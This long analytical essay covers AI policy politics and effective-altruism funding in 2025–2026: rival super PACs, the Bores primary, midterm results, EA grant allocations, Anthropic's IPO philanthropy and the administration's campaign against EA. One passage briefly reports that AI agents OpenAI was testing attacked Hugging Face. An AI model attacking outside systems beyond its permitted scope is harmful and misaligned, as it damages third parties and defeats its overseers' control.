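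A floor would solve the unions' problem but remove most of what the industry would get from the bill, because a company could comply with the federal law and still face stricter rules in California. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade association CCIA, said at the panel Keith reported on that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach". A floor would not produce one unless the federal standard were so high that no state wanted to exceed it.

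### Two networks of political committees

Leading the Future, a super PAC, started in August 2025 to support candidates who want a single, light federal standard for AI. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose strategy is to amass so much money that politicians fear becoming its target. Leading the Future has one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big), another for Republicans (American Mission), and a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. The network says it raised $125 million in 2025, but the main committee's filing shows $50.3 million, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which cites The Intercept's analysis of federal records. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

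Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First in response. It has a similar structure, with a non-profit called Public First Action, Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Anthropic's share is about as much as Bankman-Fried openly gave in the 2022 elections. It is also Public First's clearest link to effective altruism, but the link is indirect because Anthropic's leaders reject the label.

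| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | One light federal standard | Stricter rules, with states free to act |
| Largest known donors | Greg and Anna Brockman, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz | Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
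| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Neither network was among the biggest spenders of 2026. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million.

### Alex Bores

Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target. An advertisement in December 2025 claimed that his law would crush innovation and that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing him. Popular Information judged the claim about his backers inaccurate in *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. The association was indirect. Bores had received donations from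 people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to EA groups before his arrest.

Bores lost in June 2026 and blamed AI "oligarchs". Public First spent almost twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to stop him, so the sums do not support the claim that money alone defeated him. Leading the Future could still fairly present his loss as a warning to other legislators. Either the attacks were far more effective per dollar, or the two sides' spending largely cancelled out and voters preferred another candidate for other reasons. As with Carrick Flynn in 2022, a large sum from EA-linked or safety-minded donors did not win a Democratic primary.

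Leading the Future's victory mobilised AI safety advocates and later lost the group support from two donors. After protests from OpenAI's employees, Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

### The midterm results

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with help from Public First, as did Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

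Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. These rates are weak evidence of the money's effect, because Leading the Future mostly backed candidates who were already likely to win. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group lost most of its riskier races. Its worst loss was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, where the Republican senator Darline Graham lost despite $4.8 million from American Mission and a closely linked committee.

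Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republicans, several of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. We would expect this in a Democratic landslide even if Public First had spent nothing.

Both networks also largely avoided contested general elections, where they could have learned most. The Intercept found that these races had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending by late October, and that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Money goes further in primaries because they have fewer voters, but the networks also cut back after learning how unpopular data centres and AI had become.

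The money does not seem to have bought firm promises either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries in the House, called for "federal guardrails". The spending may still have bought access, which is more useful to a group that wants to block laws than to one that wants to pass them.

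Voters had moved towards the regulators' side. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The second question combines AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of their electricity bills. HR News reports that AI did not rank high in pre-election polls among the issues that decided people's votes. So the result is good evidence that support for AI companies had become a liability, but weak evidence that voters wanted audits of frontier models.

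### Leicht's warning about safety money

Leicht warned in *The Flood*, an essay published the month after the Great American AI Act draft, that AI safety donors could damage their own cause. Many employees of AI companies will become very rich when the companies go public, and some will want to spend the money on politics. Only a few organisations in Washington are ready to take it, and the most prominent have committed to joining a very broad alliance against preemption and waiting for a better deal. Money that arrives through so few channels is easy to see and attack, and it makes the whole field depend on that one strategy.

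Leicht's main example is ARI's advertising campaign against Trahan. The advertisements linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a vigil for dead children. They did not mention what her draft would do for safety. He worries that a legislator who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with the unions on other things might conclude from the campaign that the subject is not worth the trouble. He fears that safety groups will end up acting like "three labor unions in a trenchcoat", and wants donors to build a wider range of organisations that can work with both parties. He admits he is biased because he liked the draft, and he doesn't blame ARI for making a bet.

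The midterms support part of his argument, although the clearest backlash was against the other side, Leading the Future. Its money came from a handful of famous investors and executives, and it lost a $25 million donation and its main Democratic donor because of its attack on Bores. Public First was vulnerable in a different way. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the group spent more than $1.6 million in North Carolina to help Valerie Foushee narrowly win a primary against Nida Allam, a progressive. Progressives had helped to defeat the moratorium, and Public First, funded by an AI company, was now spending against one of them. Still, there is no sign that voters in November punished candidates for taking Public First's money.

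Leicht's criticism of the waiting strategy looks weaker than it did in July. Trahan kept working on the bill after the advertisements, and the three-year freeze was narrowed to three subjects and then became a floor, roughly what ARI and the unions had held out for. Their campaign may have helped, but the Democratic victory is a simpler explanation for the last change. The advertisements may also have kept other legislators away, but there is no way to know how many.

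Supporters of a better bill would also need 60 votes in the Senate. With 56 Democrats, they would have to win over at least four Republicans, and then get Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. About four Republicans were enough to stop the moratorium in 2025, when each could object for a different reason. To pass a federal floor, Republicans would have to vote for new federal duties on AI companies. Public First, which has to persuade them, has just helped elect several Democrats to Congress and lost several of its own Republicans.

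## How the two priorities share the money, 2025 to 2026

In November 2026, Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health and development had for many years received "much more money than AI". The same month, Jacob Davis, a critic of the movement, wrote in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that Coefficient Giving granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk and about $150 million to global health. These claims can both be true, because Robinson was talking about the whole movement and Davis about its largest grantmaker.

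### The sums for 2025

The fullest count comes from Giving What We Can, whose staff member Lucas Moore surveys the organisations that evaluate charities or raise money for them. There are more than 70, and most have fewer than five employees. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimates that they moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion the year before. About $1 billion of it came through Coefficient Giving. GiveWell moved about $490 million, not counting what Coefficient Giving gave it. Moore estimates how each part was divided by cause, and his percentages produce these amounts, in millions of dollars:

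| | Total | Global health | Catastrophic risk | Animal welfare | Climate and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1,000 | 350 | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| GiveWell | 490 | 490 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Whole movement | about 2,000 | 1,040 | 600 | 150 | 200 |

Global health received about 1.7 times as much as all catastrophic risks combined. The gap between global health and AI alone was larger, because some of the catastrophic-risk money went to work on pandemics and other dangers. Robinson's claim is therefore fair for the movement as a whole. Coefficient Giving, however, gave $1.40 to catastrophic risk for every dollar it gave to global health.

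Robinson's "many years" is also accurate, but it leaves out how quickly the balance is changing. Moore estimates that catastrophic risk received about 20% of the movement's money in 2024 and about 30% in 2025. The total also grew, so funding for catastrophic risk rose from roughly $240 million to $600 million.

Nearly all the growth in catastrophic-risk funding came from Coefficient Giving. Other organisations gave around $100 million to these causes in both years. Coefficient Giving supplied about five-sixths of the catastrophic-risk money in 2025, but only a third of the global health money. A group working on AI risk would therefore find it much harder to replace Coefficient Giving's funding than a malaria charity would.

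These numbers are rough. Moore divided the money by cause with help from Anthropic's Claude and rounded the results to the nearest five or ten per cent. They are good enough to show which cause received more, but differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful.

### Why the datasets disagree

Davis used an online database of individual grants, which lists $490 million for catastrophic risk, almost the same as Moore's figure. But it lists only $150 million for global health at Coefficient Giving, compared with the $350 million that Moore's percentages imply. Its total is also at least $160 million below the "over $1 billion" that Berger reported.

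Much of the missing money is probably in grants that Coefficient Giving had not yet published or does not publish. The sources may also classify grants differently. About $200 million falls outside catastrophic risk and global health in the database, compared with about $150 million in Moore's figures. Corrections for double counting are another possible cause. When Coefficient Giving pays for a grant that GiveWell recommended, anyone adding the two funders' totals has to remove the grant from one of them, and removing it from Coefficient Giving's total makes its global health spending look smaller.

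Moore's estimate is probably closer to the truth because he relies mainly on totals from the organisations themselves. If so, Davis is right about which cause received the most money from Coefficient Giving in 2025, but his ratio of more than three to one is far too high.

GiveWell reports committing $418 million in grants in 2025, while Moore counts $490 million in donations that year. The two figures measure different things, since donations that arrive in December often go out as grants the following year.

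Moore's count also excludes donations to places that no impact-focused evaluator has recommended or funded, including about $120 million of the $300 million that Founders Pledge moved. Some organisations gave him no figures. One of them, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, probably moves more than $10 million a year, so the true total for catastrophic risk is likely to be somewhat higher. But it would need more than $400 million of uncounted money to match global health. These charitable totals also exclude political donations, such as Anthropic's to Public First.

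### What other donors choose

Donations are also a rough guide to what people in the movement care about. Excluding Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, about 40% of the money in Moore's count went to global health, 20% to catastrophic risks (AI, pandemics and nuclear war), 20% to climate change and 10% to animals. Climate change received that share even though it hardly comes up in arguments about effective altruism.

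About 86,000 people gave through the movement's organisations in 2025, although Moore warns that this total counts some of them more than once. At almost every organisation, a small share of donors gave much of the money. The percentages therefore reflect wealthy donors' preferences more than a typical member's. They also leave out people who think AI is the most important problem and work on it instead of donating.

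Robinson acknowledged that AI safety currently gets "the most emphasis" in the movement, but said it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October, told AFP that he was a little put off when AI became a major cause, but now thinks he was wrong. Some members have changed their minds about AI, but donors outside the largest grantmaker have not shifted their money toward it.

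### More money for AI safety research

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety research, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It made more than 200 of these grants in 2025, so the average was below $800,000. Its spending on AI also includes policy work and training.

Berger attributes the increase to more capable models, which made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment. As a result, he says, by early 2025 researchers had enough promising directions and mainly lacked money and staff. Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approval process to move faster. Berger, who spent most of his career there on global health and American policy, says he at first doubted that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He changed his mind after several years of expecting AI progress to slow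 and seeing it continue.

Davis argues in Jacobin that this spending fails effective altruism's own test of importance, neglectedness and tractability. He says AI safety is not tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for making advanced AI safe. He also says it is not neglected, because investors value Anthropic, which he calls a leading AI safety organisation, at about $1.5 trillion.

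Berger's point about neglect confuses commercial investment in AI with spending on safety. Anthropic's valuation reflects the profits that investors expect from selling AI, and most of that money will never pay for safety research. A better measure would be total spending on safety by companies, governments and donors, which is far less. His point about tractability is stronger, but his evidence shows only that researchers can now do more useful experiments, not that those experiments will solve the problem.

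Davis also points out that safety research can make AI more capable. Training models on human feedback, for example, was meant to make them behave as people want, but it also made them more useful products. This is a serious objection to some grants, but a much weaker one to work such as testing models for dangerous abilities or writing rules for companies.

Davis's broadest charge is that AI safety money mostly supports a privileged community through conferences, think tanks and fellowships. Much of the money does pay people who belong to the movement or are close to it, but explicit spending on the movement is small. Coefficient Giving's programme for effective giving and careers had a budget of about $10 million a year, according to Moore, or 1% of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. It has risen to about $30 million in 2026. Whether an AI safety fellowship also counts as spending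 on the movement depends on the quality of the research, which Davis's figures don't measure.

In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically that year. His staff had limited time, and he preferred to spend some of it setting up new organisations that could use much more money later. By September, however, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced a faster expansion, partly because the funder expected new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so it thought money then was worth more to them than money two years later.

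### A billion dollars for GiveWell's recommendations

The expectation of new donors led to an even larger increase in funding for global health. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, and said that the assets of Good Ventures had grown by about 50% since the end of 2023. Seven months later it raised the amount for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion.

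In *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), Coefficient Giving says it is giving more mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, both from Good Ventures and from others. If many donors arrive later, they will use up the cheapest ways of saving lives, and each dollar will do less good. It is therefore better to spend more now and to help charities grow so that they can use the later money well.

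Progress in AI was a secondary reason to bring forward money for nets and vaccines, although a belief in rapid AI progress usually favours spending on AI safety. Coefficient Giving thinks that very advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less charity. A funder who expects this soon should spend a fixed global health budget earlier. Berger and Otis Reid, who leads the global health work, disagree about how soon it will happen.

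The third reason was that Good Ventures has long wanted to give its money away faster. Berger had also written in March that cuts in government aid were creating more good opportunities for donors, but the July announcement does not mention the cuts.

Coefficient Giving had to accept less effective grants to spend this much. It previously funded a health programme only if it could save a year of healthy life for about $50, and it now accepts $100. GiveWell had already lowered its own minimum, from 8 to 6 times the value of giving the money in cash. Coefficient Giving estimates that its new standard equals about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, so GiveWell's weakest grants should still be somewhat better than Coefficient Giving's. That was a large part of the case for giving GiveWell more, because moving money from the weakest Coefficient Giving grants to GiveWell should save more lives at no extra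 cost.

A recent $10.2 million grant from this budget pays to add iron to wheat flour in India. GiveWell expects the programme to reach about 30 million people a year at $0.17 each. Another recent grant, of $6.3 million, pays to give infants in Burkina Faso an antibiotic twice a year. In a large randomised trial, this treatment reduced child deaths by about 14%.

Berger also values GiveWell's safer, better-tested grants as a form of worldview diversification, since Coefficient Giving takes bigger risks on policy and science in much of its other work. Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness comparison already accounts for this, but they reached the same decision.

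The $1 billion is twice what Coefficient Giving gave to all catastrophic risks in 2025. Unless its spending on AI and biosecurity has doubled, global health will be its largest cause again in 2026, and Davis's figures will be a poor guide to that year. But Coefficient Giving calls the increase a "one-off surge", so it does not show a lasting change in how the money is divided.

GiveWell may also take more than a year to grant the money. It had committed just over $400 million by July and expected its grants for the whole year to approach or exceed $1 billion. Other donors gave it about $490 million in 2025. If they give as much again, GiveWell will have about $1.5 billion for 2026 and will probably have to carry some over into 2027.

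Because of the increase, another dollar from a smaller donor to GiveWell now does less good than it did a year ago. Coefficient Giving admits that it would be "perfectly rational" for some smaller donors to give elsewhere, but hopes that few will. Its increase is a bet that others will take over, which is less likely if the increase drives donors away.

The decision also makes GiveWell more dependent on a single funder. Coefficient Giving says that the money it expects depends on "extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive, and that it could become a much bigger or much smaller supporter of GiveWell's recommendations. A charity that hires hundreds of people for a larger vaccination programme may have to dismiss them if AI companies lose much of their value. In *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), Coefficient Giving also wonders whether there will be enough concrete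 plans, and people ready to carry them out, to use billions of new dollars.

### AI shares for mosquito nets

Coefficient Giving sometimes supports AI safety or biosecurity work by investing in companies, and it may receive shares in return. In October 2026 it adopted a rule that it will normally donate such shares immediately to the Against Malaria Foundation.

Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the commitment is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's work on AI policy "credibly independent". If Coefficient Giving kept the shares, it would gain when the companies it funded did well, and people could suspect it of supporting policies that helped those companies. A malaria charity has no role in AI policy, so it can own the shares without raising the same suspicion.

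This seems a sensible rule for new investments, but it covers only shares that Coefficient Giving receives from now on, not the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz bought in 2021. It is also a default, so it allows exceptions. The foundation warns its supporters that the gift will produce no cash for some time and that nobody knows what it will be worth.

### Anthropic's shares

Most of the expected new money would come from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, cited by Smith, estimates that selling the two companies' shares to the public could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic matters more for effective altruism because more of its founders and employees have ties to the movement.

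In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and the company then let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that all seven co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each owned about 1.8% of the company. By late November the public sale had begun, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin. If the founders still own the same percentages, their pledges are now worth about $150 billion. Giving away 5% of that in a year would amount to $7.5 billion, almost four times the total Moore counted for 2025.

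About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares to charity through a company matching programme, according to AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026).

The company is also setting up its own fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to the fund, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, 5% is worth $75 billion. Anthropic says about 20% of its shares will go to the public good through the fund and the pledges by founders and staff.

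Nobody knows how much of this will go to causes that effective altruists favour, but Transformer found some evidence that much of it might. Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell and the co-founder Jack Clark have signed Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Another co-founder, Ben Mann, wrote in 2019 that he identified as an effective altruist. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. But 30 people are a small part of Anthropic's staff, and someone who keeps the pledge may give to malaria nets and never fund AI policy.

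Anthropic's public plans don't clearly favour either cause. The company says its fund might, for example, help workers who lose their jobs because of AI, possibly through direct payments. In May its president, Daniela Amodei, told AP that she expected more support for research on disease and for sharing AI's benefits around the world, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Coefficient Giving evidently expects some of the new wealth to reach global health, and that expectation is the main reason for its $1 billion.

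Charities are already preparing for the money, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Moore advises more caution, because it is uncertain when the money will arrive and whether the donors will follow effective altruism's principles in spending it. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, warns in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities tend to change their programmes to suit the available money, and that other causes can suffer.

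### Who pays for scrutiny of AI companies

Critics worry most about how this wealth will affect groups that examine AI companies or campaign to regulate them. Many of these groups already depend on Coefficient Giving, and more of their money may soon come from people who own shares in Anthropic. The Next Web points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI could therefore rise and fall with the value of AI companies. If a serious accident made their shares collapse, the money for investigating AI would shrink when the public most needed that work.

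Kevin Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures' Anthropic shares have risen in value from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months and now make up most of its investments. He argues that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, depends on that money and so cannot judge Anthropic independently. He also says that Good Ventures pays for journalism that warns about AI, and that this creates demand for the evaluators it funds.

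The stake in Anthropic exists, but its size is uncertain. Forbes India's *Change agents* put it at about $500 million in November 2025. Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026, which would raise that to about $2 billion. So either the Forbes India estimate was much too low or Bass's $7.7 billion is much too high. The strength of his argument depends on which is right, because Good Ventures held about $10 billion in late 2025. It could lose $2 billion and keep making grants on much the same scale, while a loss of $7.7 billion would force large cuts.

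Bass also wrongly describes METR as being on Anthropic's payroll. The grant comes from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares, not from Anthropic, and the company can't withdraw it if METR publishes an unwelcome result. This is still an indirect conflict of interest. An evaluator whose main donor owns shares in an AI company should disclose that and should not be the only one to evaluate that company.

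The journalism is open to a similar objection. Transformer, which has reported in detail on Anthropic's coming wealth, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Disclosure lets readers judge for themselves, but it does not ensure that another funder would pay for the same work if Coefficient Giving objected to it.

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, worries more about the movement's growing power than about money biasing particular evaluators. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects the share sale to bring the movement many billions of dollars. The founders' pledges make this plausible, but the founders did not name the movement as the recipient. The mosquito nets also complicate this criticism, because if donors follow Coefficient Giving's example, a large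 part of their money would save children from malaria.

Berger answers such worries by saying that Coefficient Giving is not the Anthropic Foundation. That answer would be more convincing if its other donors had made their money outside AI. Moskovitz and Tuna can't personally get richer from their stake now that it has moved into a non-profit vehicle, but Anthropic's value still affects how much they can give away. Selling the shares and buying others would solve that problem, but charity would lose any further gains from the Anthropic shares.

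Anthropic will own its fund entirely through a limited liability company. Unlike a private foundation, the fund will not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns. The New Indian Express quotes Wolfolds as saying that "transparency is voluntary". Anthropic promises to report on the fund's work and not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. That promise does not apply to the rest of the company's money, which has already paid for half of Public First Action's budget.

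### Foundations outside effective altruism

Humanity AI is a five-year, $500 million programme that brings together foundations from outside effective altruism and focuses on the United States. The Packard Foundation, which records a $2.3 million grant to the programme, says its purpose is to strengthen "the voice and influence of civil society" so that AI develops in socially beneficial ways.

The programme would spend $100 million a year if the money were spread evenly. That is about the same as all the catastrophic-risk giving that Moore found outside Coefficient Giving in 2025, and a fifth of what Coefficient Giving, the biggest EA-linked funder, gave to the same causes. It is enough to support many groups that want rules on AI but have no connection to effective altruism.

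Coefficient Giving looks for the grants that would most reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and often pays for specialists who can study models or advise governments. Humanity AI focuses on who gets a say in how people build and use AI, so a union or a local civil rights group could be a strong candidate for its grants without knowing anything about how a model might escape human control. The two aims can still lead to the same demands, such as outside audits or protection for whistleblowers.

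Packard does not mention joint funding with AI safety donors in its one-sentence description of the grant, but a description that short would be unlikely to include it. Donors from both sides have already supported the same campaign without pooling their money. The Omidyar Network has backed one of SB 1047's sponsors, for example, and Open Philanthropy funded the charity behind another.

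## The campaign against effective altruism, July to December 2026

In September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, effective altruism became a target of the American government. Pentagon officials, advisers to Donald Trump and conservative writers blamed the movement for the growing demand to slow AI down. They were partly right, since donors linked to the movement do fund many of the groups that want rules on AI. But they also cited shrimp welfare, foreign aid and old philosophical essays as arguments against those rules.

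### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, they asked the government to slow down the "frontier of automated AI development". Automated development means using AI systems to build better ones, which could make progress too fast for people to check. Encode, a non-profit that sponsored California's SB 1047 and SB 53, helped to organise the letter, as did another non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards.

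A resignation six weeks later had a much bigger effect. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then, for less than two months, at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes his claim that his former colleagues "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Obsolete reported that people inside the industry already knew this, but that Coxon's message "broke through in a way nothing else ever has".

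Coxon disclosed no secret document and rejects the word "whistleblower". When *Wired* asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article hostile to the AI safety groups. His warning was a forecast, and other people at the company could judge it as well as he could. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the same evening that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He put the chance of human extinction within the decade at more than 10%.

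On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote about AI's enormous possible benefits as well as its dangers, and asked the government and the leading companies to limit the speed of development to give people time to learn to control AI. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an agreement among the companies on pace, and cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to accepting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did. Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the essay within hours.

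### From Sacks's complaint to the memo

The administration already suspected that Anthropic was behind such warnings. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). Regulatory capture means a company gets rules that suit it and hurt its competitors. Sacks also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Clark said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

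Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, two weeks earlier, and the law did require Anthropic's rivals to adopt practices Anthropic already followed. Sacks's complaint fairly describes Anthropic's interest in that law. But Anthropic never fully endorsed SB 1047, and most state AI laws deal with subjects such as deepfakes, children and hiring, so the complaint does little to explain why so many states were passing them.

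In November 2025 Sacks extended his charge from one company to a movement. He claimed that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by effective altruist billionaires including Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, had caused public distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium and has traced much of their money to a small group of donors.

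Weiss-Blatt is right that the money is concentrated, since Coefficient Giving supplied about five-sixths of the movement's catastrophic-risk funding in 2025. But that does not mean donors manufactured the public's distrust. People in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments worried considerably more about AI's present harms than about extinction, and many voters dislike data centres because of electricity bills. EA-linked donors give little to work on present harms or data centres. Moreover, Bankman-Fried had been out of philanthropy for three years.

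Trump himself took up the subject after Amodei's essay. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) quotes this remark and reports that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian".

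More posts followed. The Pentagon promised that the United States would "NEVER be an effective-altruist country", and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, called the philosophy "defective altruism", according to *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial reprinted in Hindustan Times. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes a deliberate effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

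A campaign against a charity movement was unusual for the Pentagon, but it had its own dispute with Anthropic. In February the company had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Forlini quotes Hegseth's complaint that "sanctimonious rhetoric" was being used to "strong arm the United States military into submission", which fits that dispute much better than it fits charity work or a slowdown in AI development. Forlini also gives two broader motives, fear of losing ground to China and fear that a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

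In the week of 21 September a memo about effective altruism began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it and reported, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that its writer was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo", which gives it more official standing than the evidence supports. The adviser accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also listed abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly tie any of them to Amodei.

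The memo was written for Trump, but it was also useful in an election season. Curi and Caputo found that Trump's surrogates considered Amodei an easy opponent because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because, one official said, "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. Hostility to the movement also came from a Democratic donor with money in an AI company, who told the same reporters that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

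### Did effective altruists plan it?

The Stanford Review makes the most detailed case that effective altruists used the Hugging Face attack, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation in a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown. It doesn't claim that anyone staged the attack. Its evidence is mostly a list of jobs, grants, friendships and accounts on the EA Forum. The table lists the main ties, along with grants reported by Amuse on X and others.

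| Group | Part in the events | Money from EA-linked donors | Staff ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Helped organise the letter; its general counsel reposted Coxon within 15 minutes | $516,000 recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025; also the Future of Life Institute | None given |
| Guidelight AI Standards | Helped organise the letter | None given | Co-leader Page Hedley worked at Longview Philanthropy in 2024–25 |
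| METR | Investigated the attack | Its former parent received $1.25 million from FTX's fund and said it would return it | Its founder started a student EA society; one investigator used to work at Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Investigated the attack | $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 | One investigator used to work with 80,000 Hours |
| AI Futures Project | Its head reposted Coxon within 15 minutes | More than $2 million recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025 | None given |

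These ties show that the groups share donors and, in several cases, a social circle, which matters to anyone who treats them as independent. But the ties don't show that a donor or a central group decided what the others would do. The newspaper quotes no reply from any of them. Even Amuse on X, which defends Sacks, concedes that no document shows Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, directing a post.

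Several of the newspaper's details are wrong or misleading. It says that Tallinn founded and leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre has been its executive director, and its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin. It mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but Hedley joined Longview in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed. It counts an account on the EA Forum, a public website, as a tie to the movement, and it reports whom the founder of Redwood used to date.

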